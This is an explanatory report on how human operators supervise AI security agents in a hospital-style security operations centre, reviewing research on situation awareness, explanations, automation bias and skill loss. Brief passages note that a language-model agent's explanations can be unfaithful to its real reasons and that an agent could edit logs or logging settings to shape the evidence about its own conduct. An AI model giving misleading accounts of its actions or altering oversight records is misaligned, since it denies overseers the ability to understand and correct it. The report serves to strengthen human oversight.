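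Dividing the work this way can help in normal operation but slow people's recovery when the system fails. Endsley, summarising research on the same ten levels, reports that people were slowest to recover from a failure when they had been queuing up tasks in advance for the computer.

An experiment in which students cleared boxes for ten minutes can't show how long a security analyst would need to take over a network during an attack. Kaber and Endsley's classification of operators' work may be more useful. They count accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as out-of-the-loop work, along with monitoring, because the person isn't planning or carrying out anything. By that standard, an operator in approval mode is out of the loop, even though people call this mode "human in the loop".

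A better agent won't keep operators better informed. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review that covers cyber systems as well as aircraft and cars, describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable. If the work no longer keeps operators informed, the organisation has to supply the information some other way.

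### Status displays

A live status display shows which computers are connected, which containment actions are in force and when they expire. It is the quickest source of level 1 awareness. Its main weakness is that it relies on the agent's records, which can be wrong.

Endsley's account of an airliner crash near Cali, Colombia, illustrates the danger. The crew wanted to fly to a beacon called Rozo, which their map marked with the letter R, so they entered R into the flight computer. In the computer's database, R meant a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice and several more to work out what had happened, while the aircraft kept descending towards high ground. Throughout, the display clearly showed the route they had programmed. A paper map could have exposed the error, but it used different names for some of the same points,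 and Endsley observes that people under stress are likely to ignore a separate source.

A SOC can have the same problem. If the inventory lists a computer that runs medical equipment as an office computer, the display will show it as one, and it will leave out any machine missing from the inventory.

A display can also hide how much the agent is doing to contain a problem. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine, so the pilot didn't notice the problem until the autopilot could no longer correct for it. The aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control. Similarly, a display might show everything as normal while a defence agent removes the same intruder forty times in one night. Operators should therefore be able to see repeated actions against the same target, even when every action succeeds. They should also be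 able to see whether the agent is still receiving data, because a broken sensor can make a network look quiet.

In a large incident, the display fills with changes, and operators' attention goes to whatever is brightest or newest. A separate, fixed area of the display would help them keep track of the few systems that matter most. At the hospital, it would show the records server, the operating theatres and the emergency account.

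### Logs and shift handovers

Logs are more complete than displays, but they often omit the reasons for a system's actions. In *Accountable partial understanding*, a paper on the security of systems that nobody fully understands, Dykstra (2026) warns that a defence system may log a policy change without preserving the reasoning, alternatives or uncertainty behind it. An investigator would then know that the agent blocked an account at 2:40, but not whether it had considered a conversion. Dykstra wants such systems to record the inputs they considered, their assumptions, the options they rejected and the authority they used.

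Nobody can read the whole log during an attack, so it is useful to the operator on duty only if each action on the display links to the few entries relevant to it. The other entries are for the investigation afterwards. The agent must not be able to edit the log or change what goes into it, because it would then control the evidence about its own conduct.

When the night shift ends, the day analyst has to build a picture of the system from a one-page summary of the past twelve hours. The summary tends to omit whatever the night analyst thought too minor or too uncertain to include, such as a user account that looked slightly odd at four in the morning. Handover works worst in the middle of an incident, when it matters most, because the person who understands the incident best has the least time to write anything down.

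Drone operators have a similar problem when they return from an interruption. The review *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes an experiment by Scott and colleagues that compared giving them a short playback of recent events, a timeline with bookmarks, or no help. Either format could suit a SOC, and a timeline is probably quicker to scan.

Most summaries concentrate on the past, but the incoming analyst also needs level 3 information, such as which blocks will expire during the shift, how many more laptops the agent may disconnect this hour, and which requests are still waiting for an answer. A language model can draft most of this if it lists its sources and anything it may have left out, as Dykstra recommends. The outgoing analyst should still add any doubts in their own words, since the agent has no record of them.

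### Confidence scores

A confidence score reduces the agent's assessment to one number, which appeals to busy operators. But it doesn't show the reasons for the assessment or how much harm a mistake would do. That harm matters as much for the operator's decisions as for the agent's thresholds.

Suppose an alert has a 12% chance of being a real attack, and missing an attack is ten times as bad as investigating a false alarm. Closing the alert has an expected loss of 0.12 × 10 = 1.2 units, while escalating it has an expected loss of 0.88 × 1 = 0.88. The analyst should therefore escalate it, even though it is probably a false alarm. Escalating is the better choice whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 9%.

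*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes building this calculation into the analyst's screen. The screen would show scores corrected to match real frequencies, flag uncertain cases and recommend escalation above the break-even point. To test the idea, Chowdhury and Tanvir ran two detection models on a public network traffic dataset and simulated three screens. The basic screen escalated alerts that scored at least 50%. The "misaligned" screen showed uncorrected scores and escalated at 70%, on the assumption that analysts would wait for a high score. The proposed screen escalated at 9%.

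| Detection model | Screen | Missed attacks | False positives | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Basic (50%) | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Misaligned (70%) | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Proposed (9%) | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Basic (50%) | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Misaligned (70%) | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
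| Random forest | Proposed (9%) | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The improvement is large, but the simulation involved no analysts. Each "screen" is a threshold that Chowdhury and Tanvir chose, and a 9% threshold was bound to miss fewer attacks than a 70% one. The flag for uncertain cases made no difference, because it applied to scores between 45% and 55%, which the 9% threshold had already caught. The misaligned screen clearly did harm with only one of the two models. The simulation shows that the threshold matters a great deal, but not whether a better display would get real analysts to use the right one. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a 40-person study to test this.

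The calculation also assumes that each false alarm is equally harmful. In a SOC with a queue, thousands of extra false alarms make every other request wait longer, so the right threshold depends partly on how many analysts are on duty.

People may interpret even an accurate score differently. Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, gave 41 people advice from an imperfect aid during a target detection task. Participants were more willing to follow a highly confident aid when it was an "expert" than when it was a "novice". How a supplier describes its agent could therefore change how operators respond to the same 75% score.

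### Why the agent's reasons are hard to get

Operators who want more than a number will ask for an explanation, and here the two kinds of agent fail differently.

A reinforcement learning agent has learned a policy, a mathematical function that takes in numbers describing the network and scores each possible action. In many such agents, the score estimates how much reward will follow from the action, including rewards many steps later. If an operator asks why the agent isolated a computer, the literal answer is that isolating it had the highest score, but the same is true of everything else the agent does. Training adjusted thousands of internal numbers according to results, without requiring any of them to represent an idea such as "this looks like ransomware".

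Nobody can write the policy out as a list of rules either. If an agent receives four yes-or-no facts about each of 13 computers, it could face 2⁵² situations, or about 4.5 quadrillion. An engineer can change one fact and see whether the agent's choice changes, but the result may not hold when another fact is different. An action may also make sense only as preparation for a later one, so an operator who sees the agent set up a decoy on a healthy computer can't easily tell whether this is a precaution or a quirk left over from the simulation.

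A language model agent has the opposite problem, because it can always give a reason. It generates its explanation the same way it generates other text, piece by piece, with each piece a likely continuation of what came before. Training makes the explanation sound plausible but does not guarantee that it matches the process inside the model that led to the action. Dykstra notes that such explanations may be after-the-fact, incomplete or unfaithful to that process.

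Suppose the hospital's agent explains that it blocked an account for rewriting files too quickly. The analyst checks the log and finds that the account was doing so, but the agent actually blocked it because it had not encountered the account before. The explanation gives the wrong reason for the block, even though its description of the activity is true. The analyst now expects the agent to leave slow, careful users alone, and is surprised when it locks out a new doctor the following week.

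When an agent blocks an account and gives a reason, engineers can check that reason by rerunning the case on a copy of the system with it removed. If the agent still blocks the account, something else was enough to cause the action. This test takes longer than an analyst has during an attack, so engineers have to run it beforehand or afterwards. During the attack, an analyst can read a written explanation in seconds but would need minutes to check it.

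### An experiment on explanation styles

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested which kinds of explanation help people to judge security alerts. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students with a security background each judged 16 simulated alerts as a real threat, a benign anomaly or a false positive. An AI made a recommendation on each alert and explained it in one of four styles:

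- a confidence display, such as a probability bar
- a written rationale of two or three sentences
- a counterfactual, which stated what would have changed the recommendation ("if the source address were not on a known threat list...")
- a hybrid, which showed the confidence bar first and the rationale on request.

Every participant used all four styles, with four alerts in each, and Rajhans varied the order to limit the effects of practice.

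| Explanation style | Correct judgements | Average time per alert | Workload (out of 100) | "Trust calibration" (out of 100) | Changed their first judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

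The hybrid did best on accuracy, though its lead over counterfactuals was not statistically significant. Counterfactuals took the most time and effort. Written rationales were the fastest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. With the confidence display, 42% of participants said they glanced at it but rarely looked into the details.

These results are useful hints from a small experiment. Each style received 96 judgements, so the gap between best and worst is about 16 alerts. Every condition included some explanation, so the results can't show that explaining is better than a bare recommendation. The "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the system, and a high score is good only if the system deserved that trust. Rajhans also describes changes of mind under the hybrid style as justified, but the measure counts every change,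 including those from right to wrong.

The study does not report how often people caught the AI's mistakes, which is its most important omission. A style that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise accuracy if the AI is usually right, even if it leaves them unable to catch its mistakes. Sorting alerts in 20 seconds is also easier than supervising an agent that has already started to disconnect computers. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the design guidelines preliminary and wants larger studies in working SOCs.

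For now, an organisation could reasonably show operators the system's confidence first, keep its reasons one click away, and show counterfactuals only when operators have a few minutes to think.

### When the attacker shapes the evidence

An attacker, unlike the bad weather a pilot faces, benefits when the operator has the wrong picture. The attacker can also mislead the operator, because much of the evidence in a security operations centre (SOC) is a record of the attacker's own behaviour.

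The agent's classification, confidence score and explanation, and perhaps the handover summary, are all based on the same records. If those records are misleading, all of these may be wrong in the same direction. An analyst who sees the display, the score and the summary agree may mistake this for three independent confirmations of an attack.

Dykstra distinguishes attacks on how an agent interprets its goals, on its evidence, on its authority and on its supervisors' understanding. A successful attack of any of these kinds might make the agent cut off a legitimate service, suspend the wrong account or ignore an important alert, and investigators may later find only that a policy changed.

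In Dykstra's example of bad supervision, an operator under time pressure has an "approve" button beside a generated summary but cannot see the evidence or the alternatives. This arrangement formally counts as approval mode, but Dykstra calls the operator a "liability sink", someone who bears the responsibility for a decision without being able to understand or challenge it.

Dykstra proposes checking the agent's claims against evidence that is as independent as possible of the process that produced those claims. Adding a second AI model doesn't provide this independence if both models use the same data and tools. At the hospital, independent evidence might be a maintenance schedule that the agent can't edit, a count of file changes from the storage equipment itself, or a phone call to the person who runs the conversion.

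All of these take time, and the earlier queue calculations allowed only four minutes for a review, so it makes sense to choose one independent check for each high-impact action in advance and show its result on the same screen as the approve button. Choosing the check in advance also makes it harder for an attacker to use false urgency to talk the analyst out of it. Dykstra argues from examples and reports no experiment, so there is no basis for assuming a particular success rate. An attacker may also reach the independent source, but misleading two unconnected sources is harder than misleading one.

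### When the picture goes out of date

An operator's understanding can also become wrong without any mistake or attack. For example, a supplier might update the agent's model, the network team might move the records to a new server, or a manager might allow the agent to suspend administrators' accounts. After any of these changes, what the analyst learned last month may be false, and because the changes come from three different places, the night shift may well not be told about any of them.

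Dykstra suggests measuring "invalidation latency", which is how long it takes people to recognise that their earlier understanding of a system no longer applies. If the model changes on Tuesday and the analysts find out on Friday, they have spent three days supervising the system with an outdated understanding of it. Agents can make this worse by changing things themselves, such as the logging settings that people rely on to understand what the agents are doing.

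A change notice should therefore concentrate on what operators need to expect and do differently. A supplier's list of new features rarely covers that. For a model update at the hospital, it might look like this:

| What the notice should contain | Example |
|---|---|
| What changed, and when | New detection model, from 2 p.m. on Tuesday |
| What the agent will do differently | It blocks an account after 500 rewritten files instead of 2,000 |
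| What operators should stop assuming | A records conversion will no longer run for several minutes before a block |
| What stays the same | The agent still asks before it disconnects the records server |
| What nobody has tested | How the model reacts to the X-ray department's archive software |
| What to do if it goes wrong | Call the duty engineer, who can restore the old model in ten minutes |
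| Who approved the change | The head of IT |

Organisations will be most tempted to leave out the row on untested behaviour, but it gives the analyst a reason to check more carefully when the X-ray archive starts behaving strangely.

If a notice goes out for every small adjustment, analysts will soon stop reading them. A sensible rule is to send notices only for changes that could alter an operator's decision, and simply log the rest. After sending a notice, the organisation can keep the agent on its old permissions, or make it ask for approval more often, until everyone who supervises it has read the notice and, for larger changes, practised with the new version.

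## How operators come to over-trust the system

Change notices and independent checks protect the hospital only if the night analyst reads them and is willing to believe them over the agent. The analyst becomes less likely to do either the longer the agent goes without an obvious mistake. Researchers have studied this problem in simulated cockpits since the 1990s and, more recently, in a randomised trial with security analysts.

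### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual error rate and the harm its errors could cause warrant. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on the system's output, or on the absence of an alert, despite contrary evidence. An analyst with automation bias may check the agent's output, see signs that it is wrong, and accept it anyway.

Either fault can produce an error of omission, in which the analyst fails to act because the system raised no alarm, or an error of commission, in which the analyst acts on the system's wrong advice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies of aviation and monitoring tasks found both kinds of error with older automation, and there is evidence of automation bias with AI too, including in medical diagnosis. At the hospital, the four combinations might look like this:

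| | The analyst doesn't look (complacency) | The analyst looks but sides with the agent (automation bias) |
|---|---|---|
| **Omission:** the agent misses an intruder who is copying patient records | The analyst never opens the login records | The analyst sees a doctor's account log in from abroad at 3 a.m., but assumes the agent would have reacted if it mattered |
| **Commission:** the agent wrongly asks to disconnect the records server | The analyst approves without opening the maintenance schedule | The analyst sees a conversion on the schedule, but assumes the agent has found something worse |

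The outcome is the same in every row, so an investigator can't identify the fault from the outcome alone. The right remedy depends on the fault. Putting the maintenance schedule on the approval screen would help an analyst who doesn't check it, but not one who checks it and still defers to the agent.

### Why checking falls as the system improves

A check is worth making when

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from the error > cost of the check

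Suppose a mistake by the agent costs the hospital $5,000, a check costs $5 of the analyst's time, and an analyst who checks catches four mistakes in five. If the agent is wrong in 1% of cases, the average check saves 0.01 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $40. If the supplier then cuts the error rate to 0.1%, the average check saves $4 and still costs $5. A check costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below 0.125%, or one mistake in 800 decisions.

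At that point the error rate no longer justifies checking, so an analyst who stops isn't being complacent. If the agent makes 10,000 such decisions a week, about ten will still be wrong, costing $50,000 in total. Checking all 10,000 would cost $50,000 and prevent only $40,000 of the loss, so the hospital would do better to accept the mistakes or find a cheaper check.

The value of a check depends on the kind of decision. If wrongly disconnecting the records server costs $500,000, a check is worth $400 even at an error rate of 0.1%. The analyst should therefore check every request about the server but leave most laptop requests unchecked. But the habit of approving laptop requests without checking probably carries over to server requests, especially if both appear in the same queue with the same button.

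The analyst's calculation may also differ from the hospital's. If managers count how many requests analysts close and rarely trace an outage back to an approval, a $5,000 mistake may feel to the analyst like a $500 one. At an error rate of 1%, a check then seems worth $4, and the analyst stops checking even though the hospital would still gain $35 from each check.

Experiments suggest that the effort of checking an AI's answer affects how much people over-rely on it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research that explains over-reliance as the result of people weighing benefits against drawbacks. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided.

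Easy checking also seems to have mattered in a working SOC. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe an AI assistant they built over 14 months in the SOC of a large university, where two of them worked as analysts. The assistant investigates an alert and drafts a report that presents the evidence as an analyst would, with screenshots of the pages it consulted. It can't change anything on the network. During the last four months, other analysts could choose to use it, and they reused its output in more than 90% of the cases they gave it. Banstola and colleagues conclude that adoption depended most on how easily analysts could verify the output.

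It is hard to say whether that trust was calibrated, because careful analysts would reuse most of a good assistant's output, but so would analysts who never opened the screenshots. Banstola and colleagues also found that analysts became more comfortable trusting the assistant the more they shaped its behaviour by rewriting its instructions. This helps adoption, but an assistant that follows an analyst's habits may also miss what the analyst misses.

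Another weakness of the formula in security work is that attackers can change the error rate. An attacker who learns that nobody checks the agent's decisions about laptops has a reason to look for ways to fool it there. An organisation should therefore keep checking a few randomly chosen cases, even where the average check isn't worthwhile.

### Why rare errors are hard to notice

The calculation above assumed that analysts catch four in five mistakes, however rare mistakes are. If they catch only two in five, checking is no longer worthwhile once the error rate falls to one mistake in 400 decisions, twice the threshold calculated above. There is good reason to think catch rates fall during uneventful supervision.

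Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those with the switching routine.

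Some participants in the constant condition used an automated routine that performed consistently poorly, so the experiment is evidence more about the effect of consistent performance than about the effect of rare errors. But a very good agent's performance also rarely varies. An analyst who reviews 60 decisions a shift, of which one in 1,000 is wrong, will see a mistake about once in 17 shifts. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera that found more automation bias errors when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

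In another part of the 1993 study, the participants' only task was to watch for malfunctions. They noticed the routine's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, likewise found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

Analysts in most SOCs handle several tasks at once. The hospital's night analyst investigates alerts, answers the phone and writes the handover summary, and is also supposed to notice when the agent makes a mistake. False negatives are especially easy to miss under these conditions because there may be nothing on the screen to check, so the analyst would have to search the logs unprompted.

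### The Microsoft phishing trial

The best direct evidence about security analysts comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). The agent it tested sorts emails that employees have reported as possible phishing, meaning attempts to trick them into giving away passwords or opening malware. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes and sells the agent.

The trial used 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 to be malicious and 82 harmless, and the agent had classified all 93 correctly. That left no mistakes for analysts to catch, so Bono introduced some by reversing the agent's verdict and attaching a plausible justification. For example, Bono paired an attack that imitated a Microsoft 365 message with the explanation the agent had written for a genuine one.

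Each of 167 professional analysts then judged 25 emails as malicious or not. The agent was right about 23 of them, four malicious and 19 harmless. The other two were a seeded false negative and a seeded false positive. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order, without any mention of AI.
- The sorted-queue group (59 people) saw the emails that the agent had flagged first, but didn't know that an agent had sorted them.
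- The verdict group (56 people) saw the same order, along with the agent's verdicts and explanations. Bono told them that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

Analysts earned up to $85, depending on their speed and accuracy. They scored four points for correctly identifying an attack and one for correctly identifying a harmless email.

| What the email was, and what the agent said | What the analysts did | Verdict group | Control group | Statistically significant? |
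|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, flagged | Caught it | 88% | 82% | No |
| Harmless, cleared | Judged it harmless | 86% | 65% | Yes |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | Judged it malicious | 54% | 48% | No |
| Attack, wrongly cleared | Missed it | 46% | 17% | Yes |

The last row is the trial's clearest evidence of over-trust. Each analyst saw one attack that the agent had wrongly cleared. About 26 of the 56 analysts in the verdict group missed it, compared with about 9 of the 52 in the control group.

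Part of that gap may be reasonable, though. Under the scoring rules, analysts gained by calling an email malicious only if the chance of an attack was above one in five. For the verdict group, the chance that a cleared email was an attack started at one in twenty, so they needed strong evidence to overrule the agent. The control group had no such information and suspected 35% of the harmless emails that the agent had cleared, compared with 14% for the verdict group. The agent's verdict therefore made analysts less ready to raise an alarm over any email it had cleared, which reduced false alarms but also let some attacks through.

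Bono also concludes that analysts didn't accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without checking them. They spent about 53% longer on malicious emails than the control group did, and they weren't significantly more likely to accept a false positive. This is encouraging, but each analyst saw only one seeded false positive, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points. Analysts in the verdict group still accepted more than half of the false positives.

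Bono calculated large productivity gains by assuming that analysts review only the emails the agent flags, which is how the product works. With the original 93 emails, on which the agent made no mistakes, analysts would find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. They would still find 3.1 times as many if 20% of emails were malicious, a fifth of the agent's flags were wrong, and the agent missed a fifth of attacks. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from skipping the emails the agent had cleared, and only 17% from its verdicts and explanations.

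The share of analysts' alarms that were real attacks also rose, from 42% to 100% with the perfect agent, which was inevitable because analysts saw no harmless emails. With the less accurate agent, the share was 88%, and analysts caught 70% of all attacks, compared with 79% in the control group. That difference was not statistically significant.

### Should anyone review the emails that the agent clears?

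Microsoft's agent closes the reports that it judges harmless, and Bono recommends letting it do so. Reviewing them takes a lot of time, and analysts who see the agent's verdict will probably agree with it anyway. But if seeing the verdict makes analysts catch fewer attacks, an organisation could also have them review the reports without seeing it.

In a rough estimate based on the trial's figures, 119 of 1,000 reported emails are malicious. If the agent misses 20% of the attacks and a fifth of its flags are wrong, it clears 881 emails, including about 24 attacks.

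| Review of the 881 cleared emails | Attacks that get through | Harmless emails that analysts wrongly flag | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Analysts see the verdict | 11 | 120 | 27 hours |
| Analysts don't see the verdict | 4 | 300 | 35 hours |

(The times assume that Bono's figures for each email are in minutes. The paper labels them as seconds, but they add up to its totals for 25 emails only as minutes.)

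Reviewing just the emails that the agent flags would take five to six hours, so reviewing the rest as well is a big commitment. Per attack caught, it takes about 2.1 hours if analysts see the agent's verdict and 1.8 hours if they don't. If dealing with each extra false alarm takes ten minutes, those times rise to about 3.6 hours with the verdict visible and 4.3 hours with it hidden, so hiding the verdict no longer saves time.

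Four hours of work is worthwhile if the attack would have led to ransomware, but hard to justify if nobody would have opened the email. An employee who reported an email is already suspicious of it, which lowers the risk. But the same email may be in many other inboxes, and an employee who is told it is harmless may go back and click the link.

The agent's miss rate matters even more. If it misses 1% of attacks instead of 20%, only about one attack in the 1,000 reports gets past it, and reviewing reports with the verdict visible would take more than 40 hours per attack caught. Bono's recommendation would then be sensible for most organisations. The 11 attacks in the original sample are too few to distinguish between these rates, because an agent that misses 20% of attacks would still catch all 11 about one time in twelve. Bono writes that an 80% detection rate is close to Microsoft's internal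 measurements on large samples, and expects the agent to improve. A customer should therefore ask for the current miss rate before letting the agent close reports without review.

Analysts also sometimes dismiss emails that the agent flags correctly. Those in the verdict group dismissed 12% of these attacks, which would be about 11 more in the example. An organisation that worries about the 24 attacks the agent misses should worry about these too.

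Wider research also gives a reason not to stop reviewing emails on the basis of the trial. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on alert screening, concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical SOC work. Closing a report without review is such a decision, even though it looks less drastic than disconnecting a computer. A sensible compromise would be to review a random sample of cleared emails with the verdict hidden, and all cleared emails for the few employees whose accounts could do the most damage.

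### West Point cadets and the public

If some people are less prone to over-trust than others, an organisation could try to recruit them or find out what makes them different. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all 25 or younger and with some university education.

Participants had ten seconds or less to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The adviser was described as either extensively tested or still in testing.

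Kahn and colleagues looked at easier rounds in which an AI contradicted a participant's first answer. Across all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following its advice and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and performance in practice rounds.

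The cadets' trust was also better calibrated, because it depended on how much testing the adviser had undergone. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for the well-tested adviser as for the less-tested one, while the young members of the public made almost no distinction.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military and AI education helped, but acknowledge that their study can't prove it. West Point selects its students, and they expect to use such systems in combat, so they may have been more careful from the start. The cadets were also much better at the task. They were correct 77% of the time in practice rounds, while the public was correct 52% of the time, which is close to guessing. Statistical adjustment may not fully remove that advantage. The public data are also from 2022 and the cadet data from 2025, and people's experience of AI changed a great deal in between.

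The West Point experiment tested only errors of commission. Every participant received an explicit recommendation, so no one could miss something because the AI gave none. In the phishing trial, seeing the agent's verdicts reduced analysts' accuracy most on attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared. The West Point experiment can't show whether cadets would do better on attacks like these.

### Analysts who distrust useful tools

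Cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice. They rejected correct advice in 44.4% of the rounds that Kahn and colleagues analysed, compared with 45.1% for the public. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. People who are less likely to over-trust an AI can still trust it too little.

Distrust can be just as harmful. In 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. An analyst in a SOC would make a similar mistake by reconnecting an infected server because the agent raised a false alarm about it last week.

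Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, watched people sort alerts in a simulated SOC with the help of an AI that was sometimes misleading. Some participants accepted its recommendations with less and less scrutiny. Others became sceptical after an early mistake and kept overriding it even when it was right. Assertive wording made participants more likely to accept a recommendation, whatever its quality.

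Malamas and Koutras describe these patterns without giving rates for them, and their explanation is incomplete. All participants saw the same alerts in the same order, so they all encountered the same early mistakes. The sceptics may have been the people who noticed those mistakes, in which case the difference in trust came from the participants as much as from the AI. Some participants were also not professional analysts.

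Surveys of analysts' opinions are harder to interpret as evidence of undue distrust. In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), security experts assessed an AI that writes rules for detecting intrusions. They were fairly positive about its understanding of context, but 70% rated their trust in letting it deploy those rules on its own at 2 or lower. Their low trust may be justified if the tool makes mistakes. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025) found that 45 analysts who had a language model for ten months used it mostly for routine, low-risk tasks, such as interpreting technical data and editing text. Such caution is under-trust only if the tool would have done better than the analysts in the cases where they ignored it.

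False alarms often cause operators to under-trust a system, so suppliers have a strong incentive to reduce them. In *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* (2024), a review of 48 articles on SOC automation, Tilbury and Flowerday derive a set of requirements, including that tools should compete on low false positive rates. They add that SOCs cannot tolerate false negatives. But the easiest way to cut false positives is to raise the threshold for an alert, which increases false negatives. A supplier could therefore win analysts' trust with a tool that misses more attacks, and nothing would prompt analysts to look for them.

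### Designing against over-trust

One remedy is to have analysts record their own judgement before they see the agent's. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, because it interrupts the habit of accepting an answer without thinking. According to *AI Watchdog*, such methods reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites an experiment in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias among 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The methods failed most clearly among participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

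*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, the methods that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome. An analyst who has to type a judgement 60 times a shift is likely to start typing "looks fine" without assessing each case.

Judging first could also make under-trust worse, since people may defend an answer they have committed to. All the participants in the West Point experiment answered before they saw the advice, and they rejected a great deal of good advice. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so the order may not be the reason. A SOC that adopts this method should still measure how often analysts reject correct verdicts as well as how often they accept wrong ones.

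The method suits approval mode and decisions that can wait a few minutes. At the hospital, the screen could show the analyst the activity on the records server and the maintenance schedule, along with the question "Attack, conversion or unsure?", and reveal the agent's verdict only after the analyst answers. The method doesn't work in veto mode, because the agent's action already reveals its verdict.

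Blind second review avoids that problem because a different person can do it later. A day analyst might receive 20 of the previous night's cases, including some the agent acted on and some it ignored, without any sign of which were which. This is too late to stop a fast attack, but it can find an intruder who is still in the network, and it helps the hospital estimate how often the agent misses things. Seeded errors can supplement the review when real mistakes are too rare to measure.

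The second reviewer has to be independent as well as blind. Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, gave security tasks to 21 master's students, ten of whom could use language models. In one task, the students matched four defensive strategies to four kinds of threat. The unaided students' answers varied for every strategy, while all ten students with AI gave the same answer for two of the four. The study was very small, but it shows the risk that if both reviewers consult similar models, their agreement may be worth little more than one opinion. The AI did help with easier questions. For example, 88% of the students with AI correctly judged one email to be harmless, compared with 18% of those without.

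Showing analysts the agent's error rates takes fewer resources than either of these methods. In their review, Tilbury and Flowerday recommend disclosing a tool's reliability over time as well as its confidence in each alert. Their *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers* (2024) lists appraisal of the automation's performance as one of four factors for reducing automation bias. The cadets' response to the amount of testing suggests that at least some people use this kind of information.

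Knowing the system's average accuracy is not enough, however. The verdict group in Microsoft's trial knew that 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct, and nearly half the group still missed the seeded attack. Suppose an agent clears 1,000 emails and is wrong about 50. It makes eight mistakes on 800 newsletters and 42 on 200 emails that ask the reader to sign in somewhere, so its error rates are 1% and 21%. The average alone gives an analyst no reason to treat one email differently from another, but an analyst who knows both rates can review just the 200 sign-in requests, a fifth of the emails, and cover 42 of the 50 mistakes.

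To calculate such rates, the organisation first has to find the agent's mistakes, and blind review is one of the few ways to find false negatives before they do damage. The samples need to be fairly large, because even if reviewers make no mistakes and find nothing wrong in 100 cleared newsletters, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. The organisation also needs to restart the figures after a major update, and attackers may switch to whichever type of email the agent handles worst.

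None of these methods gives an analyst more attention. Since participants in the 1993 experiment noticed failures very well when they had nothing else to do, a large SOC could give one analyst at a time the sole job of watching the agent, and rotate the role so that nobody does it for a whole shift. The hospital can't do this at night, when it has only one analyst. It could instead set the agent to hold back routine notices for a few minutes whenever the agent asks the analyst about the records server, so that the analyst has only one thing to judge.

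## How operators lose skills, or never acquire them

Limiting the night analyst's screen to one decision helps only if the analyst is able to make it. Analysts need experience of both ransomware and records conversions to tell them apart, and they used to get it from routine work that the agent now does. Without that experience, an analyst can check every request carefully and still get the answer wrong.

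### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how operators in industrial plants lose skills or never acquire them. Designers tend to see operators as unreliable, so they automate as much of the work as they can. Operators keep the tasks that designers couldn't work out how to automate and gain two new ones, watching the system and taking over when it fails.

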